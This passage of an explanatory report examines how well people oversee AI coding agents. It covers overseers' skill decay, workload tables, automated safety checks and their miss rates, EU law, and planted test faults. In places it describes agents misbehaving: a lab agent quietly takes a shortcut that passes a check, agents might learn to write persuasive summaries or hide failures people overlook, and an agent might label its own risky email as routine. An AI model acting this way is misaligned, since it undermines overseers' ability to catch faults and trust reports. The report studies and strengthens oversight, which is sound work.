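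Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group, so their experiment cannot prove that automation caused the errors. But a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found a similar pattern. They trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted, but their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. *Flying the Needles* (2016), however, tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach and concluded that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills too. That matters less for an engineer, whose oversight is almost entirely thinking.

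Pilots might stay in practice by following closely what the automation does. Roughly every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts strayed more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suspect that these pilots had lost the habit of following the flight's progress. But they measured the thoughts and the errors in the same session, so the result may only show that distracted people make mistakes. The study does not establish whether an engineer who watches AI agents attentively will keep the skill to judge their work.

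### Doctors before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared the same experts' work before and after AI arrived. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the researchers could still see how 19 doctors performed without it.

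The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. In the three months before the AI software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI. If the difference reflects a real decline, about six patients in every 100 left with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found before the software arrived.

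The study was observational, however, and AI was not the only change. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra work might explain the decline. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would happen if chance had inflated those centres' earlier results. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

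The results with the software running are inconclusive. On those days, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, below the original 28.4 percent, but the difference could be chance. The software may have made up for part of a loss of skill, or the clinics may have become busier.

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have forgotten anything. Budzyń and colleagues think it unlikely that such experienced doctors' skills would change much in a few months for other reasons. They suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be a change in effort, which more practice might not reverse. The study is a good reason to test experts regularly, though it is a weak basis for predicting how much skill they will lose.

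### Novices who never learn

Experiments on learning to program are better controlled. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience, to complete two short tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to all of them, so even the experienced programmers were novices with it. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

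The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill closest to oversight. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, while the typical participant with AI ran into only one.

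Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched session recordings and sorted the participants into six patterns. In three, people had the AI write or repair the code, and average scores were between 24 and 39 percent. In the other three, people asked about concepts, requested explanations along with the code, or questioned the AI about code it had just written, and average scores were between 65 and 86 percent. Each pattern had between two and seven people. Participants also chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions may have learned more anyway.

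The experiment used a chatbot assistant and took about an hour. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more because they require even less participation from the user. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

In other experiments too, doing well with AI was poor evidence of learning. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used AI scored 89 percent on a coding assessment, and students who worked without it scored 69 percent. But on a quiz about the work straight afterwards, the AI group scored 41 percent and the other group 53 percent. The gap was about the same two days later. Twelve of the 29 students in the AI group could not recall a single line of their code, compared with one of the 26 in the other group.

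A broader view of the evidence is less alarming. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled ten studies of programming students, published between 2023 and 2025, with 1,069 participants. They measured the difference between students who learned with AI and those who learned without it in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary:

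| Final test | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI allowed | +0.76 | +0.24 to +1.28 |
| AI not allowed | −0.06 | −0.36 to +0.24 |

On average, students who had learned with AI did about as well without it as other students, but the interval is wide enough to include a moderate loss or a modest gain. Whether students lose or gain may depend on how they are taught. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 95 undergraduates in which AI helped them learn about construction engineering if they had a structured way of prompting it, but made almost no difference if they did not.

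A manager cannot tell from finished work which novices are learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of a programming contest website, points out that one programmer may use AI to replace practice and another to get more from practice, and both may produce the same output. Testing programmers without AI helps to distinguish the two. A company that plans to promote a junior engineer to oversee agents should therefore give the engineer such a test first, however good their record looks.

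### When the supply of experts runs out

A company can come to depend on experts it cannot replace, as Bainbridge warned of automated plants, even if no individual loses skill. Suppose six engineers learned the customer database by working on it directly, two leave each year, and a newcomer needs two years of direct work to learn it. If the company stops hiring today, it will have no experts in three years. If it resumes hiring when only two remain, those two will leave a year before the newcomers are ready, and the newcomers will have nobody to learn from in their second year.

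Every engineer in this example could keep a green rating until the day they left, so the company also has to count how many people could do the job and how many are learning it.

There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that records of AI use cover huge numbers of workers but mostly show them using skills they already have. Experiments can show whether people are acquiring new skills, but only on a small scale. The paper states that the evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale. A company can still count how often it happens among its own staff.

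### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities it requires, including critical judgement, knowledge of the work and awareness of the situation. Overseers have fewer chances to look for evidence and consider alternatives than people who do the work themselves.

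The cited evidence comes from several fields. It includes the endoscopy study, research on people who lose track of automated systems, and interviews in which developers described feeling distant from code they had to review. It also includes early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and accounts from users who found it hard to stay engaged.

These sources make the claim plausible, but most concern people who used AI to do a task, and none followed people who oversaw agents for months to see whether they got worse at catching faults. The claim also combines lapses of attention, which rest can fix, with loss of knowledge, which takes study or practice to restore.

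The paper's most original argument is that poor oversight could also change the agents. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and often judge agents by how users respond to them. Suppose a tired engineer approves the deletion because the agent's summary is confident and easy to skim. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training may favour similar summaries, which make the next engineer less likely to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer rewards approval as a substitute for correct, carefully checked work. Agents might also learn which failures people tend to overlook.

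Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop but do not measure it. Whether it occurs depends on how much weight a developer gives to approvals and whether other signals, such as later discovery of the missing invoices, correct them. They advise developers to compare approvals with an independent measure of oversight quality before training on them, which is sensible whether or not the loop occurs.

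They also ask developers to build support for overseers into the product. An agent could let the engineer record a judgement before showing its own recommendation, or ask at a risky moment what assumption the approval depends on. It could present related actions together, and software could check whatever needs no human judgement. Employers should provide regular practice without AI, training in the errors to expect, breaks and rotation. They should not reward people for approving quickly, or have an agent's work approved by someone who benefits from its approval.

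Some of these measures have drawbacks. Employers could track whether an engineer's reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adjust their behaviour to suit what is tracked. They also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less. Nobody has yet shown that the full set of measures preserves an overseer's skill over a year.

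### Skills that people can afford to lose

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. This difference is a good reason to think oversight is harder than searching, but it doesn't show that overseers will get worse at it.

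People have long given up skills that machines made unnecessary. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering exact code syntax will matter less as AI tools spread, and left it out of their quiz. An engineer who has forgotten how to write a database query will notice and can look it up, but one who has forgotten that deleting accounts also deletes invoices will see no reason to look anything up. A skill is therefore fairly safe to lose if its owner will notice the lack and have time to make up for it. Otherwise the company should make sure people keep practicing the skill, or arrange the work so that oversight no longer relies on it.

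New skills may also replace old ones. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers about what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 12 percent described new kinds of work centred on building for AI agents and directing them. Developers also described learning new skills with AI and writing down their unspoken knowledge as standards for it to follow. These are self-reports, and people who can direct an agent may not be able to catch its mistakes. In the study of silent defects, experience with agents made no detectable difference to success, but participants fixed many more defects after seeing their earlier results. This suggests that people can learn to check better if somebody tells them what they missed, which rarely happens with ordinary approvals.

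The research does not yet show how fast an engineer's judgement declines with AI use. It tested pilots who had to take over from automation, doctors who had to work without it, and programmers who had to learn something new. *It's Complicated* (2026) cites a review which found that most studies of personalised AI help in computer science courses lasted a single semester. Maier and colleagues call for long-term studies that include experienced developers who may lose skills after adopting AI. Until such studies exist, a company has to measure the decline in its own engineer's judgement.

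### Giving a skill rating an expiry date

In an interdependence table, a rating that depends on skill also needs to include which skill, how often the person uses it, how it was measured, and when the rating expires. "Database knowledge" is too vague, because an engineer may write excellent queries and still not know what a deletion removes.

Zinsli and colleagues rate practice as low if people rarely apply the knowledge, medium if they apply it occasionally but irregularly, and high if they use it continuously and reinforce it regularly. Approving commands does not count as practice in predicting their effects unless the engineer makes a prediction and finds out whether it was right.

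The engineer's entries might look like this, with invented ratings and dates. In this example, the company tested all three rated skills on 1 December 2026.

| Skill | Use in the role | Test without AI | Rating | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what a deletion will remove | low | predict the effects of 20 commands, then run them on the test copy | orange | 1 March 2027 |
| Find faults in code an agent wrote | medium | find the faults in 10 changes | yellow | 1 June 2027 |
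| Restore the database from a backup | low | restore the test copy within 30 minutes | green | 1 March 2027 |
| Write queries from memory | low | none, since the engineer can look up the wording | not needed | none |

Aviation rules are a model for the last column. Casner and colleagues describe rules that let pilots fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but took away their right to fly on instruments, which takes more thought, after six months. The engineer's three-month limit for rarely used skills is a cautious starting point, because the pilots in the 1971 study had lost some of their thinking skills after four months. Those pilots had stopped flying altogether, so an engineer who still does some of the work may keep the skill longer. The company can extend the limit if several tests in a row show no decline, and should shorten it if the engineer's score drops sharply.

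The tests should use new commands each time, or they will measure how well the engineer remembers the last test. They should also include unfamiliar faults, since practice with a few standard failures may not have helped the pilots with other failures. A small change in score is weak evidence of a change in skill. An engineer who correctly predicts 17 of 20 deletions in December and 15 of 20 in March may have lost no skill.

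When a rating expires, the company should leave the cell blank until it has tested the engineer again. Some events, such as a change to how the database handles deletions, should end a rating early because the engineer may remember the old rules perfectly and apply them with confidence.

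## Redesigning the oversight role from the completed table

After checking the engineer's speed, attention, understanding and skill, the company can complete the interdependence table and decide how to change the role. The table below rates the engineer on checking the agents' commands to the live database, where a mistake does the most harm. The ratings are invented, though the first one draws on Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

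| Capacity | Engineer | Reason | When the rating stops being true | Possible support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that an action needs scrutiny | orange | has 7.5 seconds for each action, and dangerous ones are rare | after about 50 prompts, or 25 minutes | automated check: orange; administrator: red |
| Know the state of the system | orange | can follow one agent's changes but not four agents' at once | after any meeting or break | repository's list of changed lines: orange |
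| Judge what the action will do | orange | could not reliably predict what a deletion would remove | on 1 March 2027, or sooner if the database's rules change | administrator: orange |
| Obtain evidence that would expose a fault | orange | could try a command on the test copy, but rarely has time | when the test copy no longer matches the live database | database's own count of affected records: orange |
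| Stop the action in time | green | the agent waits for an answer | when an agent gains permission to act without waiting | none needed |
| Repair the damage | orange | can restore last night's backup, but not orders placed since | when the nightly backup fails | administrator: red; agents: red |

Five of the six items are rated orange, which means the engineer needs help with them. The last column shows who could help and marks in red anyone who cannot.

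According to the bottom row, nobody in the company can recover both the deleted records and the day's orders after a bad deletion. Until someone can, the agents should not be able to delete live records, however good the other ratings are.

If a rating holds only for a while, the role should be limited to that period. The engineer may know what one agent has done only until the next meeting, so the agents should stay paused afterwards until the engineer has caught up. Attention is a harder case, because Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on, so ending each session after 25 minutes would not solve the problem.

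The green rating depends on a setting that somebody else may change. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that new sessions in most of its Claude apps would start in auto mode on several plans. An engineer who had never chosen a default could find that the agents no longer waited for approval of any action the automated check classified as safe.

### What to do about a row that fails

The simplest choice is to slow the agents down. The engineer has time for 20 proper checks an hour, so the company could run one agent at two-thirds of its usual speed. This needs no new software and helps with several rows of the table at once, because the engineer would have time to look things up. But the company would lose five-sixths of the agents' work.

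Batching has smaller drawbacks. If the agents held their requests and presented them every half hour, grouped by task, the engineer could choose a good time to review them and see the combined effect of a series of commands. Properly checking each hour's requests would still take 90 minutes. The engineer could save time by judging each group as a whole, but might then miss one bad deletion among nine good ones.

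Making actions reversible is the natural answer to the stop sign, because people can still undo a mistake that nobody noticed at first. This often takes little work. For example, a mail system can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it.

The company could also have the engineer review plans instead of single commands. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single requests, which suggests that people are more willing to use their judgement on plans. An engineer who reads "delete customers inactive for two years" before the work starts also has time to ask the accountant about it.

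However, the agent may not do what the plan describes. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's test. The researchers found the shortcut only by going through the agent's steps. Approving a plan therefore works best for limits that software can enforce, such as which tables an agent may change.

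An automated check can handle routine actions because it reads every command and does not tire. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack its check with simulated harmful actions. After Anthropic improved the check, it missed 7 percent of these actions, down from 12 percent. Some rules need little judgement. For example, Anthropic built the check never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

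If the company does not automate routine approvals, the engineer probably will. By June 2026, about 48 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let the agent run practically any code without asking.

Sharing the role makes sense when someone else already has what the engineer lacks, as the administrator and the accountant do. A second engineer with the same background would add time for oversight but would probably miss the invoices too.

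Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend practice and rotation, which suit ratings that decline over time. Regular practice at predicting deletions could maintain the engineer's judgement, and a colleague could take over after lunch, but neither would enable anyone to read 120 commands an hour.

If none of these repairs a stop sign at a reasonable cost, the company should not let the agents do that kind of work. The ban can be narrow. For example, a permission setting can keep agents out of the live database without anyone having to watch them, and they can still write and test code. A manager who prefers another remedy should be able to explain why it is worth the extra risk.

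### What a second checker adds

A company that adds an automated check to the engineer's approvals may hope that each will catch what the other misses. Anthropic's experiment makes it possible to test this hope, because its human testers and its automated check judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, and subtraction gives the rest:

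| | Human refused | Human approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The automated check let 116 commands through. The testers refused 13.6 percent of all the commands, so if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116. They refused only 6, or 5.2 percent, which would rarely happen by chance.

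The testers refused 14.6 percent of the commands that the check blocked, nearly three times the share they refused of those it allowed, so the testers and the check tend to miss the same commands. The most likely reason is that some dangerous commands look more innocent than others to people and software alike. Tiredness is a less likely explanation, because a tired tester would miss both the innocent-looking commands and the obvious ones.

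The check alone stopped 89.0 percent of the commands, and adding the testers raised that to 89.6 percent, or 943 commands. The gain was tiny partly because the testers and the check made overlapping mistakes, and partly because the testers caught so few commands. Even if their mistakes had been unrelated, the combined figure would have been about 90.5 percent. A second checker's value depends on how much it catches of what the first one misses. One that caught half of the 116 commands the check missed would have raised the total to 94.5 percent.

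At these rates, the engineer's agents would get 0.40 dangerous actions a week past the automated check alone, and 0.38 past the check and the engineer together. The engineer would stop one additional dangerous action about every 49 weeks.

In the experiment, however, the testers and the check each evaluated the commands without access to the other's decisions. Engineers who know that software has already passed a command may look at it less carefully, as people tend to do with automation that performs consistently, though they may look more carefully if they receive far fewer prompts. The experiment did not test either arrangement, so 89.6 percent is not a forecast for a real team.

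The best second checker has different information from the first. In the biology laboratory, the lead researcher checked an agent's analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines did not rise and fall in turn, something had gone wrong. The plot took seconds to read and did not depend on the agent's explanation. However, it could still look right if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame.

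The database's count of affected invoices helps the administrator in a similar way, but it would not show that an agent had chosen the wrong 4,000 accounts if none of them had invoices.

### What reversible deletion would require

Suppose the company changes the database so that deleting a customer only marks the account and its invoices as deleted, and a separate program removes marked records later. The engineer can then undo a bad deletion in a minute without losing the day's orders. The rating for repair rises from orange to green, and the stop sign disappears.

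But now somebody has to notice the mistake before the removal program runs. The accountant is the person most likely to notice that invoices are missing, when closing the month's accounts. If an invoice disappears on 1 March and the accountant finishes the March accounts on 10 April, nobody may notice for 40 days. A 30-day delay before removal would be too short, so the company might choose 60 days.

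The agents must not be able to run the removal program or shorten the delay. Every other program that uses the customer table has to ignore marked accounts, or the company may send offers to customers it thinks it has deleted. The page may also stay slow, since the records are still there. If a customer has a legal right to have their data erased, somebody has to make sure that happens.

These requirements also belong in the table. Most are easier to check than an engineer's attention. For example, a technician can find out in a few minutes whether an agent can run the removal program. The accountant's monthly review is an exception because it relies on a person, so the company would need evidence that the accountant would notice the missing invoices.

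### The engineer's new role

With reversible deletion in place, the company can divide the work like this:

| Work in an average hour | Number | Who checks it | Engineer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily reversible actions, such as edits in the repository | 105 | automated check | none |
| Actions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing code or emailing customers | 12 | engineer, before the action | 9 minutes |
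| Deletions from the live database, now reversible | 3 | administrator, once a day, with the database's counts | none |
| Plans for new tasks | 2 | engineer, before the work starts | 4 minutes |

The engineer's checks now take an average of 13 minutes an hour, down from 90, assuming each action takes 45 seconds to check and each plan takes two minutes. That barely fits into the 15 minutes available, and a busy hour would exceed it. The company could remove one of the four agents or give the engineer more time. If it allows 20 minutes an hour, checking fills 65 percent of that time on average, which leaves room for busy periods and for reviewing a few of the routine actions.

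The administrator gets 18 deletions a day. At two minutes each, they take 36 minutes, so somebody has to remove that much other work from the administrator's day.

The engineer now receives 14 requests an hour, or 84 a day instead of 720. The company could limit sessions to three hours, or 42 requests, to keep each one below the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers did worst. This limit is a cautious guess, since nobody knows whether the number of prompts or the time spent made the testers do worse.

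The new division also changes how rare dangerous actions are among those that people check. If all the dangerous actions are among the 15 an hour that people now check, they make up one in 125, compared with one in 1,000 before. The research on rare targets suggests that this would make them easier to catch. But if the automated check goes first and removes 89 percent of the dangerous ones, only about one in 1,100 of the actions that reach a person is dangerous. The engineer would have enough time to check properly but would again be looking for something very rare.

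Fixed rules should decide which actions go to a person. If the agent made that decision, it could classify its own email to customers as routine, and the engineer would never see it. A rule that sends every outgoing email to the engineer would be cruder but easier to test.

### Making the role worth doing

A job can be manageable but too dull for anyone to do well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports a 2025 study of what overseers want. Twelve people with grading experience, in four groups of three, had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

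Most participants began by re-marking the answers themselves and comparing results. They later judged this inefficient, and some reported feeling bored, frustrated or useless. One who set out to find students whom the AI had wrongly failed had a better experience than the rest. In a second session, the groups designed their ideal screens on paper. They wanted a clear role, an understanding of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other overseers and with the AI.

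The researchers combined these wishes with SMART, a model in which satisfying work is stimulating, gives people mastery and autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. They used both to derive twelve points for designers to consider, including variety, feedback, freedom over timing and methods, and a manageable load.

For the engineer, variety might mean reviewing plans and spending part of the day writing code themselves, which would also maintain their knowledge. The company could give feedback by telling the engineer what each refusal had prevented. One group in the study wanted a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with other graders. A similar page for strange commands would give overseers something to talk about, and they might learn from it which mistakes to expect.

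Some ideas from grading don't suit an engineer who oversees agents. Two groups left out the accept button for individual answers to avoid slipping back into marking everything themselves. The AI's grade then stands unless somebody objects, which in Baum and Laux's terms changes the overseer from a gate to a switch. This is reasonable for a grade, which the university can correct next week, but not for an email to every customer, which can't be recalled.

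Some participants preferred the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, but these may not be the ones that most need checking. One group wanted an AI penguin that danced when a student had answered well, and the researchers warn that a humanlike AI could bias the people who oversee it. The study offers evidence about what makes oversight unpleasant, but it was small and did not measure whether any of the designs helped people find more errors.

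### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column below matches these five things to the engineer's table. This matching is an interpretation and not part of the law.

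| What overseers must be able to do | Closest capacities in the table |
|---|---|
| understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | notice; know the state |
| stay aware that people tend to rely too much on its output | notice |
| interpret its output correctly | judge |
| decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | stop; repair |
| intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state | stop |

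The list has no separate entry for obtaining evidence. An engineer could interpret the agent's summary perfectly and still not know about the invoices. The second item is also weaker than it may appear, because people who know about over-reliance can still over-rely. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine this provision and how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for over-reliance between the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them.

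The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, with exceptions for some police and border work. Judging by Anthropic's figures, a company should not assume that two separate checks will catch twice as much as one. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake.

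Organisations that use high-risk systems have duties too. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists competence, training, authority and "the necessary support" as things their overseers must have. The engineer's 20 minutes an hour and the database's counts would be sensible examples of that support.

The engineer's role may well fall outside these rules. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain that most agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. High-risk status depends mainly on whether the system is part of certain regulated products or serves one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. They also consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

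According to the law firm Arthur Cox, draft guidelines from the Commission make clear that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so a company cannot avoid that category by adding a reviewer.

There is still time to prepare for the EU's rules on high-risk AI systems. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) reports that EU governments gave final approval to a delay in June 2026. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028.

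Detailed guidance is incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and the Commission plans further guidelines on how to meet the requirements. A draft European standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has headings on reaction time, overload, testing for over-reliance, reversing an output and cases where people cannot intervene in real time. These headings overlap with much of the engineer's table. DIN, the German standards body, invited comments on the draft until 7 October 2026, so its details may change. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), an international draft, also offers guidance on human oversight.

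Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends building in a "forced error mode", in which the system makes deliberate mistakes to test whether its users trust it too much. It also recommends assessing people after their training. These recommendations are not binding, but a company could adopt both now, whether or not the law covers its agents.

### Blame and authority

Some critics argue that the main effect of many oversight roles is to provide someone to blame. In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure that others did more to cause, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

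Passi and Singh, in a July 2026 piece for the research institute Data & Society, apply the term to people who use AI agents. One of their examples is OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent for ChatGPT, which told users "you're always in control" because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions. They respond that a pause button is useful only to someone who can tell what the agent has done and when to press it. They argue that developers emphasise such buttons partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

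Supporters of human oversight share some of these worries. Gaube and colleagues, citing Ben Green's 2022 work, say that oversight is sometimes not humanly possible. They consider this problem most serious when poor design creates an illusion of control, because people are then responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

The criticism fits the engineer's original role very well. The company expected the engineer to do 90 minutes of checking every 15 minutes, and the log would have shown the engineer's approval beside every mistake. It is less clear that companies create such roles to shift blame. Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows how hard it is to check an agent's work, but they did not study managers' motives. A manager who never calculated how long the checking would take could create the same role in good faith, and the engineer would be no better off.

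There is still a good case for keeping a person with real authority. Software can estimate whether a command is dangerous, but it may lack information about what the company wants. When Anthropic's check wrongly classifies a dangerous action as approved by the user, the user is the best person to correct it. A person can also answer to the customer whose records have disappeared, which an agent cannot usefully do.

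Passi and Singh want to keep people involved too, if organisations give them the means to do the job. They recommend deciding in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its passwords, make it repeat its work or challenge its results. They also recommend making these duties part of a person's job instead of adding them to a full workload. Gaube and colleagues would add oversight at other levels. While the engineer deals with individual actions, somebody else should look for patterns over weeks and have the power to change the agents or how the company uses them.

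The description of the engineer's new role should therefore include what the engineer is not responsible for. The engineer is responsible for the plans and the 12 actions an hour that they approve. The administrator is responsible for the daily review of deletions, and whoever sets the automated check's rules is responsible for what it lets through. If a manager cuts the engineer's checking time from 20 minutes an hour to five, the manager should be responsible for the mistakes the engineer no longer has time to find.

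## Testing the oversight in use

The engineer's new role works in theory, but every rating in the interdependence table is a prediction of what someone will do on an ordinary working day, and some predictions turn out to be wrong.

A colour is too vague to test, so the company should replace each colour with a statement that a result could contradict. The numbers below are invented.

| Capacity | Prediction | Test |
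|---|---|---|
| Notice that an action needs scrutiny | the engineer refuses nine in ten dangerous requests, even late in a session | plant dangerous requests among the real ones |
| Know the state of the system | the engineer can say what each agent changed in the past hour | pause the work without warning and ask |
| Judge what the action will do | the engineer correctly predicts the effects of 17 commands out of 20 | run the commands on the test copy |
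| Obtain evidence that would expose a fault | the engineer looks up who will receive an email before allowing it | plant a well-written email with the wrong recipients |
| Stop the action in time | the engineer halts all four agents within 30 seconds | rehearse it |
| Repair the damage | the engineer undoes a bad deletion within a minute | rehearse it |

Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection, in which a person notices that a working system is doing something wrong, from handover, in which a person takes over from a system that has failed. An overseer may be good at one and poor at the other, so the company needs to test both.

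### What the usual measures show

Most companies already collect some numbers about their overseers, but few of the numbers are about detection.

| Measure | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | a person answered the requests | whether the person would have refused a bad one |
| Time per request | a two-second answer was not a proper check | whether a two-minute answer was reading or a phone call |
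| Confidence | how sure the overseer feels | whether the overseer is right; people in the study of silent defects were confident about most of those they missed |
| Activity, such as tests and comments | the overseer did something | whether it could have exposed the fault |
| Incidents | some faults got through | faults that nobody has found yet |
| Planted faults caught and missed | how often the overseer catches a known fault | faults unlike the planted ones |

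People can easily mistake activity for oversight. In interviews before the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, one AI user said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the user mostly said "yes", "no" or asked the AI to fix something. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery instead of merely checking that an approval button exists.

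Regulators have begun to suggest planted faults too, such as Spain's "forced error mode". *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have planted fake threats to test security screeners for more than 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation regulator was introducing scanners that sometimes showed a fictional gun or other threat. Officials hoped this would make security staff more diligent. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) points out that screeners would otherwise get little feedback, because real threats are so rare.

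The system, called threat image projection, inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it planted one. If it did, the screener examines the bag's image again without the planted weapon. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to plant a threat in 2.9 percent of bags. To find out how many planted threats it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones, they measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than luck. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a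 first impression or for comparing groups, took about 100 planted threats per screener. Decisions that affect a person's job call for at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. Depending on the half-year, reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 planted threats per screener, and reaching 0.9 took between 357 and 728.

The numbers rose because screeners' scores rose. Once most screeners were catching over 90 percent of the planted images, their scores were too close together to distinguish the best screeners from the good ones. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90 percent.

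They also compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79 percent of these items. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had roughly one and a half times the odds of passing a covert test. The scores are therefore related to real detection, but they were higher than the covert test results. A company should likewise expect its engineer to catch fewer real faults than planted ones.

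### Planting faults among the engineer's requests

To test the engineer, software could replace the text of an approval request with a dangerous command, as in Anthropic's experiment. The command must be unable to run even if the engineer approves it. After the engineer answers, the software reveals that the command was a test and shows the original request for the engineer to approve or reject.

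The engineer now receives 84 requests a day, or 420 a week. Planting faults at the airport's rate would mean about 12 a week. Reviewing them at 45 seconds each would take only about two minutes a day, but somebody would also have to write them.

The company must also count the harmless requests that the engineer refuses, because an engineer who refused everything would catch every planted request. The airport study could not count mistaken rejections, because screeners reject many bags for reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid and the system recorded only the total number of rejections.

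A good planted request resembles the mistakes agents really make. Wang and colleagues found that most errors in their 95 failed runs began as wrong decisions or invented facts. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence against the error was available before the failure, but usually no agent acted on it. A realistic planted request would therefore look sensible but conflict with something the engineer could look up. A command to erase the whole disk would mostly test whether the engineer was paying attention at all.

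Planting faults also changes the miss rate it is meant to measure, because people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common. With the automated check in place, about one in 1,100 of the actions reaching a person is really dangerous, while roughly one in 33 requests would be a plant. The plants may keep the engineer more alert to real dangers, which is partly why airports use them. But if the company stops planting faults, it can no longer assume that the last score applies.

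### How many planted faults are enough

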